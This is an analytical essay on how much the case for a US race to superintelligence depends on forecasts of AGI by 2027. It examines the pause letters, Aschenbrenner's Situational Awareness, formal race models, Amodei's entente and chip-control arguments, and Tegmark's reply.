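# Short AGI timelines as an argument for racing

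## Why one risk argument has led to calls for both a halt and a race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work of human experts. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Many researchers, company heads and policy writers believe that superintelligence could be catastrophic. Some fear loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against their developers' intentions in ways people can no longer correct, and some fear that one state would use the technology to dominate the rest. But they disagree sharply about what to do. One camp wants development to stop. Another, which includes several American national-security essayists of 2024 and 2025, wants the United States to build superintelligence first. One of the second camp's main reasons is that these writers expect AGI around 2027, which they think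 leaves no time to agree on a stop and little time to prepare for a race.

People who draw opposite advice from the same premise must differ on some other premise. They may differ on when AGI will arrive, but their beliefs about what rivals will do, and about how far behind those rivals are, could matter as much or more.

### The 2023 pause letter

The best-known call to stop is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's survival. The institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. Meanwhile, labs and outside experts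 would write shared, independently audited safety protocols strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. More than 31,000 people signed. MIT Technology Review's *What's changed since the "pause AI" letter six months ago?* (2023) names Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among them.

In March 2023, the signatories argued that labs were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could reliably understand or control. They held that developers should build powerful systems only once they have good grounds for confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that more powerful systems require stronger grounds. They saw no such grounds at the time, so they concluded that training should stop until somebody produced them.

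The rule about confidence includes no forecast, and it would apply in the same way to a system due in 2027 and to one due in 2040. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, explains that the institute assumed AGI was possible and would come "sooner than many expected", but that it might be wrong. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, goes further and tells its readers that superintelligence might take months or decades and that they should act as if little time is left. Supporters of a pause treat not knowing the date as a reason for caution.

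OpenAI's position at the time partly overlapped with the letter's. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the company would operate as if the risks were existential. Altman thought stopping development forever was neither possible nor desirable, but he foresaw a point at which the most advanced projects should agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used. The letter quoted that passage and said the point had come. So part of the dispute in 2023 was about when to impose a limit that both sides could imagine using.

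Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, saw the same danger as a reason to hurry. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he wrote that controlling AI much smarter than humans is an unsolved problem and that failure could be catastrophic. He concluded in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* that the United States must win the race.

The Future of Life Institute expected an objection about foreign rivals and answered that nobody wins by developing a system that might be uncontrollable, and that six months is too short for anyone else to catch up. The second answer is a claim about the size of the lead, which the institute did not support with any measurement. In the same document, the institute also admitted that the governance measures the pause was meant to start would take longer than six months, so a pause long enough to finish them would need a larger lead or the participation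 of whoever was catching up.

When the six months ran out, the institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* went much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Five Nobel laureates signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Because this prohibition has no fixed end date and could last for decades, the question of who might catch up is harder to dismiss than it was for a six-month pause.

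### What each side compares the race with

The letter called for every key developer to stop, so its alternative to racing is a world in which nobody trains the dangerous system. A writer who expects China to continue regardless compares an American superintelligence with a Chinese one. Humans could lose control of either, so on this view that danger is no longer a reason for the United States not to go first.

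*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this reasoning formally as a race in which failure ruins all the players. Each player weighs deploying AGI first against letting the other deploy first. If catastrophe is equally likely and equally bad either way, it cancels out of the comparison, and the players race however large the catastrophe is. This result depends on the strong assumptions that coming second means something close to losing sovereignty and that waiting gives the second player no protection against the first player's mistakes. If a joint stop is really available, the comparison changes, because stopping then lowers the chance of catastrophe.

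A second model, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), varies the winner's advantage from 0, where coming first brings no benefit over coming second, to 1, where the winner takes everything. Each government either pauses completely, which counts as fully safe, or races at a 15% risk of catastrophe. A government gains almost nothing by accepting that risk when the advantage is near 0, but may accept it near 1 for fear of subordination. Both the 15% figure and the all-or-nothing choice are assumptions, and the paper defends the second as closer to how governments decide. The model is useful for finding the conditions under which a purely selfish state would prefer a moratorium.

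In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, meaning enough superiority for one state to overcome all opposition. They also argue that racing raises the risk by adding to nuclear instability and making safety research less likely to work. They point out that wanting to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage is as much a reason to cooperate as to race.

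None of this reasoning depends on when AGI will arrive. A forecast becomes an argument for racing when someone uses it to rule out the joint stop, by claiming that governments cannot negotiate one before AGI arrives. That claim needs its own support, covering how long negotiation takes and what would happen in the meantime.

### Stopping, slowing and hurrying

People in this debate use several terms loosely. A halt is any stop to the development of more capable AI, and a pause is a halt meant to be temporary. The 2023 letter asked for a pause, while the 2025 statement asked for a halt with conditions for lifting it. Pacing limits how fast capabilities advance without stopping development. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made the term prominent in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, but he now wants developers to keep training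 models while slowing down enough to make them safe and to let outside evaluators confirm it.

Racing means speeding up AI development to reach AGI or superintelligence before a rival. Companies can race without state help. Mobilization is a state-led effort that directs money, energy, chips, staff and security towards winning, and it takes far longer to organize than it takes one company to decide to train a larger model. An argument that there is time to race therefore does not establish that there is time to mobilize.

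### Arrival date, speed of the rise and size of the lead

Forecasts in this debate often bundle together three quantities: when AGI arrives, how quickly superintelligence follows, and how far ahead the leading country is.

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. Strictly, it is a spread of probabilities over dates, although people usually quote a single year. A short timeline puts AGI within about three years of the time of writing. The forecast depends heavily on what the forecaster counts as arrival. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The review also finds that people with similar training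 who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions, and that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may choose different policies because their aims, options and tolerance for risk differ.

The second quantity is the speed of the rise from AGI to superintelligence. The usual reason for expecting a fast rise is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Amodei thinks this is starting to happen across the industry. A rapid rise driven by this feedback is called an intelligence explosion, a phrase the philosopher Toby Ord traces to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. The feedback does not guarantee an explosion, however. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord shows that the most extreme form, growth that would become infinite at a finite date, is harder to achieve than recent economic models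 suggest. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite at a finite date. Much depends on the generation time, which is how long each generation of AI takes to produce the next. If it is six months, there can be only two improvements a year, regardless of how capable the researchers are.

The lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present level of capability. Suppose that country A reaches AGI in January 2028 and stops for six months to test its systems, while country B keeps working. If A's lead is two months, B draws level in March and has worked four months beyond A's level by the time A restarts. If the lead is two years, B still has 18 months to go when A restarts in July. AGI arrives on the same date in both cases, but A can accept the delay with a two-year lead and probably can't with a two-month lead. Aschenbrenner uses the same two leads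 to argue that a larger lead improves safety.

If A continues without stopping after it reaches AGI, the lead it needs depends on how quickly superintelligence follows. If that takes less than a month, a two-month lead is enough for A to have superintelligence before B has AGI. If it takes ten years, even a two-year lead leaves A eight years away from superintelligence when B reaches AGI. Moving A's arrival at AGI from 2028 to 2038 changes none of these intervals, but it gives both governments ten more years beforehand, in which the lead might grow, shrink or pass to B.

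Measuring a lead is less simple than the example makes it look. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates the gap in capability from the calendar lag, which is the time since the leader stood where the follower stands now, and both of these from the time the follower needs to catch up. The last is what "lead" means here. In Gan's model the follower's monthly progress has two parts:

progress per month = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

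The second part is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader to the follower. Gan sets δ at about 0.106, so diffusion closes roughly a tenth of the remaining gap each month. It supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start, but this share shrinks as the gap narrows. A follower with a six-month calendar lag therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months.

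Those figures are illustrative. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to them, so the 12 months is not evidence about China. Still, the comparison shows that knowing a rival is "six months behind" is not enough to tell whether the leader could pause for six months and stay ahead. Under the first set of assumptions it could, as the Future of Life Institute claimed, but under the second it would lose its lead before the pause ended. The lead, measured in time, can also shrink while the capability gap stays the same, because computing power keeps growing during a pause. By the 24th month of a mutual pause, Gan's follower could close the original gap in 5.74 months.

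The capability advantage a given lead provides depends on how fast AI capability rises, which can't be inferred from a forecast of the year the rise begins. In Gan's scenario, a leader at full speed takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, and it covers the second half of that distance in the last three months. A two-month lead near the end is therefore a far larger capability advantage than the same lead near the beginning.

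The three quantities are distinct but may not be independent. Altman wrote in the same 2023 essay that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI followed by a slow rise. They expected coordination to be easier if AGI came soon. They also expected the rise to be slower, because there would be less of a "compute overhang", a stock of existing chips that a new discovery could put to use at once. The racing essays, by contrast, usually assume that an early date makes coordination harder. Each view depends on a claim about how governments, companies and chip supplies change over time, as well as on the date itself.

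One question about the case for racing is how much it depends on AGI arriving around 2027, and how much on a small lead or a fast rise that would be just as worrying in another decade. Another is whether the United States would still do better to race than to negotiate or pause if AGI were likely to come later, or if nobody could say when.

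## The argument from AGI by 2027 to a national project

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. OpenAI had just fired him, according to The Free Press' *Who Should Control AI’s Most Dangerous Secrets?*. He had spent the previous year there researching how to control AI systems smarter than people. The early chapters of *Situational Awareness* are mostly a forecast. The later ones, on laboratory security, control, China and a government project, use that forecast to argue what the United States will and should do.

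Aschenbrenner never lists the steps of this argument. He meant each essay to stand on its own, as he explains on his website, For Our Posterity. Read together, the essays come down to six premises:

1. AGI is plausible by 2027.
2. An intelligence explosion follows within about a year.
3. Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage to whoever has it.
4. China can compete, either by stealing American work or by building its own.
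5. Governments cannot agree on a halt and verify it in that time.
6. A larger lead buys time for safety.

He concludes that the American state must take over the effort to build superintelligence and secure it against theft. He expects the takeover in 2027 or 2028.

### How AGI would lead to superintelligence

To support premise 1, Aschenbrenner extrapolates the growth of computing power, the gains from better algorithms, and the improvements that turn a chatbot into an agent that can work on its own. He finds it "strikingly plausible" that models will do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. That ability is narrower than AGI, but it is enough for the next step of the argument, because he thinks automated AI research would soon supply whatever the first systems lack. He calls his story the single most likely scenario for the decade, but says the error bars are very large.

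He also thinks that if AGI doesn't come within five to ten years, it could be a long way off. Spending on computing and the gains from specializing chips for AI can't keep growing at their present rate, so he expects progress to slow in the 2030s. Anyone who accepts this has to prepare both for AGI soon and for AGI much later, but the political chapters focus on the early case and mention slower development only in passing.

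Premise 2 starts from a count of researchers. By 2027 Aschenbrenner expects AI companies to run tens of millions of chips, measured in units of Nvidia's A100. He assumes that a chip costs about $1 an hour and that a dollar buys about 33,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a language model produces. The chips would then generate roughly a trillion tokens an hour. He assumes a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour:

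1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 170 million people

He rounds this up to 200 million, reserves half the chips for experiments, and gets about 100 million automated researchers working day and night, compared with a few hundred human researchers at a leading lab in 2024.

Adding researchers would not speed up progress in proportion, because they also need chips to test their ideas. So Aschenbrenner assumes only a tenfold speed-up. Algorithms have been gaining about half an order of magnitude in efficiency each year, so ten years of progress in one year would come to five orders of magnitude. He thinks a gain of that size took models from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compares to going from a preschooler to a bright high-school student, and this gain would start from AGI.

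The tenfold figure is the weakest part of the calculation. Aschenbrenner reports an objection from his friend James Bradbury, who thinks the tens of thousands of machine-learning researchers at universities add so little to progress at the leading labs because they lack computing power. If he is right, adding millions of automated researchers without adding chips might not help much either. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics were working on other problems, that they don't know what the labs know, and that they can't work at 10 or 100 times human speed. This explains why academics are a poor comparison, but it doesn't show that automated researchers would get ten times as much out of the same chips. For that claim he relies mainly on his own judgement and that of colleagues who think careful planning would prevent many wasted experiments.

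He also gives a slower version, in which the transition takes two or three years. In 2026 or 2027, AI systems that can do engineering but have blind spots make research 1.5 to 2 times faster. A year later, AI does more than 90% of the work and research is three times faster. In 2028 or 2029, research becomes ten times faster and superintelligence follows.

Premise 2 is about an interval, so it does not depend on when AGI arrives. If AGI arrived later, there would probably be more chips to run it on, and therefore more automated researchers from the start. But the length of the interval matters a great deal to the politics. Aschenbrenner allows that regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly. He rejects it here because he expects a year in which the situation changes every week, and he thinks officials would have to manage that year like a war.

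### What the winner would gain

Aschenbrenner supports premise 3 with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had time to dig in. The American-led coalition barely matched Iraq in troops, tanks and artillery, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, including guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

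He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and he infers that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's in the Gulf War. At about ten years of progress per year, this holds only for a lead of two or three years, which would match the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years. A one-year lead would equal only about ten. He thinks a lead of months might also be enough, because the first superintelligent systems might shut down a rival's forces by hacking, before anyone had built new weapons.

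The comparison leaves out the time it takes to turn designs into deployed weapons. In 1991 the coalition's weapons were already in service and its crews had trained on them. A superintelligence would at first produce only designs, which someone would have to manufacture and deploy. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to do this quickly, though he grants that there are frictions nobody can foresee. China also has nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not. He answers that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones could sabotage nuclear forces, and mass-produced interceptors could stop the remaining missiles. He doesn't estimate how long any of this would take. The Gulf War is therefore good evidence that a gap of decades can be decisive, but much weaker evidence that a lead in AI would open such a gap before a nuclear-armed rival could react.

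Premise 3 does not depend on AGI arriving by 2027. If a two-year lead would be decisive in 2029, the same reasoning would apply to a superintelligence built in 2045.

Aschenbrenner argues separately from premise 3 that an American victory would be better than a Chinese one. Past dictators feared coups and uprisings, he argues, but one with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with obedient robots, use AI to search every citizen for signs of dissent, and so rule permanently. He says he doesn't know what the Chinese Communist Party intends and that it might behave responsibly abroad, but he is unwilling to risk it. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach 2026) quotes an interview in which he says that the survival of both liberal democracy and the Chinese Communist Party is at stake. If China's leaders agree that their party's survival is at stake, they have as much reason to fear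 an American lead as he has to fear a Chinese one.

### How China could catch up

In mid-2024 Aschenbrenner rated Chinese language models as no better than those of second-tier American labs. He still thought it unwise to dismiss China, and compared it to Google, which looked far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 but was competing seriously a year and a half later. He sees two ways for China to catch up (premise 4).

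One is to build more. China could already make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as the A100, though he concedes that nobody knew how many good ones it could produce. He estimates that Huawei's best AI chip cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, which he thinks a determined state could afford. Electricity is the harder constraint. He expects the largest training cluster of 2030 to need about 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of American electricity production. In the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total, while American capacity barely grew.

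The other way is for spies to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, or the methods used to train it. Aschenbrenner thinks the methods could be worth as much as a cluster 10 to 100 times larger. As evidence that the labs protect themselves poorly, he notes that Google DeepMind placed its own security at level 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. He also cites an American indictment, according to which a Google employee stole AI code by pasting it into Apple Notes and exporting the notes as PDF files. He predicted that, without better security, American labs would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026.

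He worries most about a theft just before the intelligence explosion. If China stole a model that could do AI research, it could start its own explosion, however far behind it had been, and the American lead would disappear immediately.

The threat of theft does not support racing in the same way as the threat of being outbuilt. Building faster is an obvious response if China is outbuilding the United States, but it also gives China more to steal, and the obvious response to theft is security. Aschenbrenner recognizes this and would accept slower research in exchange for better security. He argues that the country is better off keeping its advantage at 90% of the present pace than losing all of it at full pace.

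Paul Christiano, who heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, shares the fear of theft. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview he gave as a private citizen, he put the chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three without a slowdown. He wants the labs to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their weights and secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal the superintelligence halfway through the intelligence explosion, and the labs would no longer be able to slow down. In 2024 Aschenbrenner described the same choice between pressing ahead with poor security and waiting for better security at the risk of losing the lead. He wanted a crash programme to start early enough to avoid that choice. If no such programme exists when the labs face it, premise 4 can be a reason to stop.

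A later AGI would change premise 4, but it isn't clear whether the change would favour the labs or China. Aschenbrenner thinks that protecting weights against a state takes years of preparation, so the labs would benefit from more time. But China could use the same years to improve its chip factories and build power stations. The date matters more to his sense of urgency than to the claim that China can compete at all.

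### Why he rejects a treaty, and the deal he would offer

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He thinks the American and Chinese governments will take the risks seriously only once they believe AGI is close. By then they will also believe that a side a few months behind may never catch up, so each will have the most to lose by signing a treaty just when they become willing to consider one.

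Even if they signed, he expects the treaty to fail through breakout, in which one party abandons or evades the agreement and wins before the others can respond. He contrasts this with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals but each kept thousands of warheads. A country that cheated by building a few hundred more would still have faced destruction, so it had little to gain. He thinks a halt on AI would be more like a world with no nuclear weapons, which would be less stable because the first country to rebuild a few would dominate. He also cites the naval limits of the 1920s as disarmament that made matters worse because technology was changing fast. He questions how well climate treaties have worked, even though he considers climate a far easier problem.

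He qualifies these claims by saying that the instability applies "if the race is tight" and in the early phase around superintelligence, and by describing the odds of a good enough agreement as slim.

The breakout argument depends very little on AGI arriving by 2027. It requires a fast intelligence explosion (premise 2), a decisive advantage for the winner (premise 3), and two countries that are close in AI capability. If those conditions hold in 2040, a treaty signed then would be just as fragile. The date matters for a different claim, that there isn't enough time to negotiate a halt and build the means of verifying it. Aschenbrenner implies this claim through his timetable more than he argues for it in his treaty passage. He expects Washington to become alarmed around 2026 or 2027 and superintelligence to arrive by 2030.

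Even here, a later date would help less than it seems to. In his account, governments become alarmed when they see what AI can do, such as write most software or hack critical systems. If AGI came ten years later, these warnings might too, leaving governments no more time between the alarm and the explosion. They would gain time only if they acted on forecasts instead of waiting for demonstrations, or if progress between the first warnings and AGI were slower.

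He says little about verification. He supposes that a treaty-breaker could start a crash programme in secret, but he doesn't discuss what inspectors could see. By his figures, a leading training cluster in 2028 would use about 10 gigawatts, as much as a small or medium-sized American state, and a country would struggle to hide a new one. But he also expects the gains during the intelligence explosion to come mainly from better algorithms. A country could pursue those in existing data centres that everyone knows about, so counting power stations would not be enough to verify compliance.

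Aschenbrenner wants an agreement with China eventually. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he would have it offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and promise not to interfere in their affairs or use superintelligence to attack them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules and limits on military uses. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries got help with civilian nuclear technology in exchange for not building weapons, and American military power backed the bargain. He proposes a closer arrangement with allies, like the secret agreement by which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb.

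So he and the supporters of a halt disagree partly about when to seek an agreement. They want one while nobody has superintelligence, and he wants one after the United States has a lead. He thinks adversaries will accept because they will know they can't win. But they would have to rely on the promises of a country they could no longer resist, and they might prefer to attack the American data centres while they still could. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the incentives for a first strike will at first be tremendous. He offers the deal partly to remove them, but it can do so only if China believes the promise.

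### What a lead would buy

Aschenbrenner's safety case for racing is premise 6. *Situational Awareness* argues that the usual way of controlling AI will fail with superintelligence. Developers now train models by having people rate their answers, which works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one, but nobody could rate a million lines of code in a programming language the AI invented. In an intelligence explosion, developers might go within a year from systems they can supervise to systems they can't, and the first serious failure might be a catastrophe.

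His plan is to align the first systems that are slightly better than human experts, and then use them to work out how to align their successors. He calls this muddling through, and admits that it is in some sense a terrible plan given the stakes. Developers might also need to stop for six months during the explosion, or put most of their computing power into safety research instead of making the next model more capable. A two-year lead leaves time for that, but with a two-month lead he thinks the United States would race through its own explosion without any margin for safety, and the world would come close to destroying itself even if the United States won.

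He offers no historical case or model for this premise. A lead could plausibly make this possible, but the leader might not use the opportunity. By his own account, no lab in 2024 had shown much willingness to make significant sacrifices for safety. The leader would also have to know how large its lead was, which is hard if the rival works in secret or has just stolen the weights. And a government that had raced for years because it feared a Chinese victory would have to slow down when it seemed closest to winning.

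The date matters to premise 6 in one respect, because the number of years left before AGI affects whether the United States can still enlarge its lead. Aschenbrenner believed in 2024 that the United States was ahead and was about to leak its advantage away. A forecast of AGI by 2027 made that a reason to act immediately. If AGI were twenty years away, the lead in 2024 would be weak evidence of who would be ahead when it arrived.

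Aschenbrenner has campaigned against a pause, and he thinks the main hope is for democracies to have a healthy lead. But he wants whichever side leads to be able to pause during the intelligence explosion, when the systems to be tested exist and millions of automated researchers are available to study them. He worries less about misaligned superintelligence than about new weapons of mass destruction, wars and dangers nobody has thought of, and he adds that humanity relied too much on luck to survive the Cold War.

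### Predicting the project and recommending it

Aschenbrenner calls the national effort "The Project". In the timetable of *Situational Awareness*, a few hundred leading researchers move to a secure site in 2027 or 2028, the intelligence explosion begins in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence exists by 2030. He expects the government's relationship with the labs to be something like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture of AI labs, cloud companies and the government. He doesn't think the state has to nationalize the labs. They would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

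He says his main claim is that this will happen, whether or not anyone likes it. He bases it on how the American government has behaved in other emergencies. In late February 2020, officials were still playing down Covid. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The atomic bomb took longer. Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 at first, and the full effort began in December 1941. Both cases support the prediction that Washington will act late and on a huge scale. But by the time the money came, everyone could see the threat from Covid, and in the case of the bomb the country was at war. A forecast of superintelligence may not be enough to produce the same response.

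Aschenbrenner gives different reasons for his claim that the government *should* take over. A security expert told him that even if a private company did everything it could, China would probably still manage to steal the weights if that were its top priority, and that only something like a government project could reduce the chance to single digits. He also thinks no chief executive should command what may be the most powerful weapon in the world, and that companies competing for customers can't be trusted to slow down when safety requires it. These arguments against private control support The Project only if the government would do better. Aschenbrenner says he is not confident that the government would be competent, but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

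Whether a national project will happen is a separate question from whether it would be good policy. Aschenbrenner connects the two by arguing that if the project is inevitable, it should start early, because the government will need a couple of years to secure the labs and merge them. That is reasonable if the project is inevitable. But if the government would not otherwise take over, someone who urges it to start early is helping to create the project and can't defend it as inevitable.

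*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that by describing AI as a matter of national survival, Aschenbrenner makes the dangerous race he describes more likely. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who held that states failed to remove the great threats of the 20th century because they treated them as problems of national defence rather than as dangers to humanity as a whole. Aschenbrenner's own account gives the criticism some support, since he expects American advances and investment to make the Chinese leadership take AI seriously. A declared national project would presumably do so faster. But his critics would also have to show that China would hold back if Americans described the problem differently, and he could reply that Chinese leaders can see AI's progress for themselves.

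Aschenbrenner has kept to a short timeline. He now runs an AI investment fund, and critics say this gives him a financial stake in his forecasts. Vesti.bg's *Изтекло писмо за ИИ* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, describes a leaked letter that he reportedly sent to investors on 28 November 2026. In it, he reportedly predicts AGI between the middle of 2027 and the end of 2028, unless a serious technical obstacle or regulation gets in the way. He expects governments to treat AI primarily as a matter of national security by 2027, with tighter export controls, special status for computing clusters and limits on where staff may work. He also predicts a contest between the United States and China like the Cold War. If Vesti.bg has summarized the letter accurately, premises 1 and 4 have changed little since 2024. The conclusion looks softer, since the American effort described in the letter relies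 on partnerships between the state and private companies, and none of the five predictions in the summary is a single government project.

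## How much the date matters in other national-security texts of 2024 and 2025

Aschenbrenner's case for a national project combines a forecast of AGI by 2027 with claims that would hold in any decade. Because he relies on both, readers can't tell from his essays how much the forecast contributes. Other writers of 2024 and 2025 shared his fear that China might get the technology first, but they gave different dates, or none, or recommended something other than a crash programme. If any of them reached his conclusion without his date, the date isn't necessary to it. For the other texts, one can check whether the advice would still follow if AGI arrived ten years later than the writer expects, with the other claims unchanged.

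### A coalition that gains a lead and then offers terms

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) contains the plan closest to Aschenbrenner's. The plan takes up only a few paragraphs, and most of the essay is about the good AI could do in medicine and in poor countries. Amodei dislikes the term AGI and instead writes about "powerful AI", a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. This is a higher bar than matching human experts. He thinks such a system could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. He sets the question aside and assumes it will come reasonably soon, because his subject is the five to ten years after it arrives.

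Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, since it would probably improve the propaganda and surveillance that autocrats already use. He therefore wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI is created. His "current guess" at how to achieve this is an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies secures its chip supply, scales up quickly and keeps chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to build military superiority, and it would share the benefits of AI with countries that support it, as the United States offered civilian nuclear technology under Atoms for Peace in the 1950s. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually be better off giving up the competition.

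Like Amodei, Aschenbrenner wants to gain a lead first and offer terms afterwards. But Amodei wants an alliance to do this, and he expects private AI companies to cooperate closely with governments rather than merge into a state project.

The main argument would still hold if powerful AI arrived ten years later. If democracies should be ahead when it arrives, that applies whether the year is 2026 or 2036. The advice to scale quickly would be harder to defend, because a coalition with ten more years could spend some of them working on its supply chain or on safety, and a lead it gained in 2026 might not last until 2036.

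The plan depends more heavily on the assumption that even a temporary lead in AI can produce military superiority. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei argues that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would still face physical limits, such as the time it takes to build hardware and to run experiments that intelligence can't speed up. He doesn't apply these limits to weapons, and like Aschenbrenner, he doesn't estimate how long the weapons would take to build.

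### Why Amodei wanted chip controls for 2026 and 2027

Three months later, Amodei's reasoning relied much more on the date. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that rivalled some of the best American ones at a lower cost, and Nvidia's share price had fallen by about 17%. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei argued that American controls on chip exports now mattered more, although some people had concluded from this news that the controls were pointless.

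He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's base model was about as good as American models seven to ten months older, so its lower cost fit that trend. He explained that companies spend such savings on training smarter models. He therefore expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have the chips by then. Huawei's chips were much weaker than Nvidia's and might be in short supply, so China would have to import what it needed.

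If China got millions of chips, Amodei expected a "bipolar" world in which both countries had powerful AI. He thought that even if the two were at parity, China might pull ahead by directing more talent and money to military uses and by drawing on its industrial base. If China didn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, at least for a while. He thought only well-enforced export controls could bring this about. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth around $1 billion. Amodei thought smugglers could hide trade on that scale but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion.

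A ten-year delay in powerful AI would undo most of Amodei's case for chip export controls. In February 2025 the host of the podcast ChinaTalk raised Nvidia's objection that selling fewer chips to China creates more customers for Huawei. Amodei conceded that China would probably catch up in chipmaking over 10 to 15 years, but he called that timescale "almost irrelevant" because he placed the critical period in 2026 or 2027, or 2030 at the latest. If powerful AI arrived in 2037 instead of 2027, it would come when he expects China to have competitive chips. The controls could no longer determine who had it, and they might have helped Huawei to grow.

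Amodei's figures also give a rough idea of how long the controls could hold China back if AI did arrive on time. Suppose the first such system needs a million chips in 2027, and the number needed then falls fourfold each year:

1,000,000 in 2027 → 250,000 in 2028 → 62,500 in 2029

After two years, the number of chips required is close to DeepSeek's reported stock in 2025, and Amodei doesn't believe the controls were designed to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. If the first system needed four million, reaching that level would take three years. These figures probably understate the delay, since some of the fourfold gain may come from better chips that China couldn't buy, and China would need more chips to run millions of copies. Still, chip controls alone may provide a lead of only a few years. Amodei suggests that recursive self-improvement could make such a lead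 last. His case for controls therefore depends on fast progress after AGI as well as an early date for it.

In the same interview, Amodei explained that he preferred chip controls to racing because a country that stays ahead by speeding up has less time to be careful than one that holds its rival back. He thought some acceleration would be necessary anyway. He suggested that with a two-year lead, the United States might spend six months making its systems safe. Aschenbrenner proposed getting such a lead mainly through better security and a national building programme.

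Amodei kept his views on both the date and the controls. In January 2026 he thought powerful AI might be only one to two years away, according to Fortune (2026). That month he also objected to American plans to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Anthropic later cited an estimate that Huawei would have 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. If that estimate is right, China isn't catching up in chips within Amodei's critical period, though the estimate is weak evidence about 2037.

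### Tegmark's reply to the entente strategy

Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, answered Amodei's first essay in October 2024. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, also known as *The Hopium Wars*, he argues that the entente strategy is against American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. He calls the contest a "suicide race" because he thinks people are unlikely to learn how to control AGI in time if developers scale up quickly.

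For Tegmark, an early date counts against racing because it leaves researchers less time to learn how to control AGI. Ten more years would weaken his objection only if researchers used them to solve that problem. Otherwise, the objection would be as strong in 2037 as in 2027. It depends on whether control comes before AGI, which can't be determined from a forecast of AGI alone.

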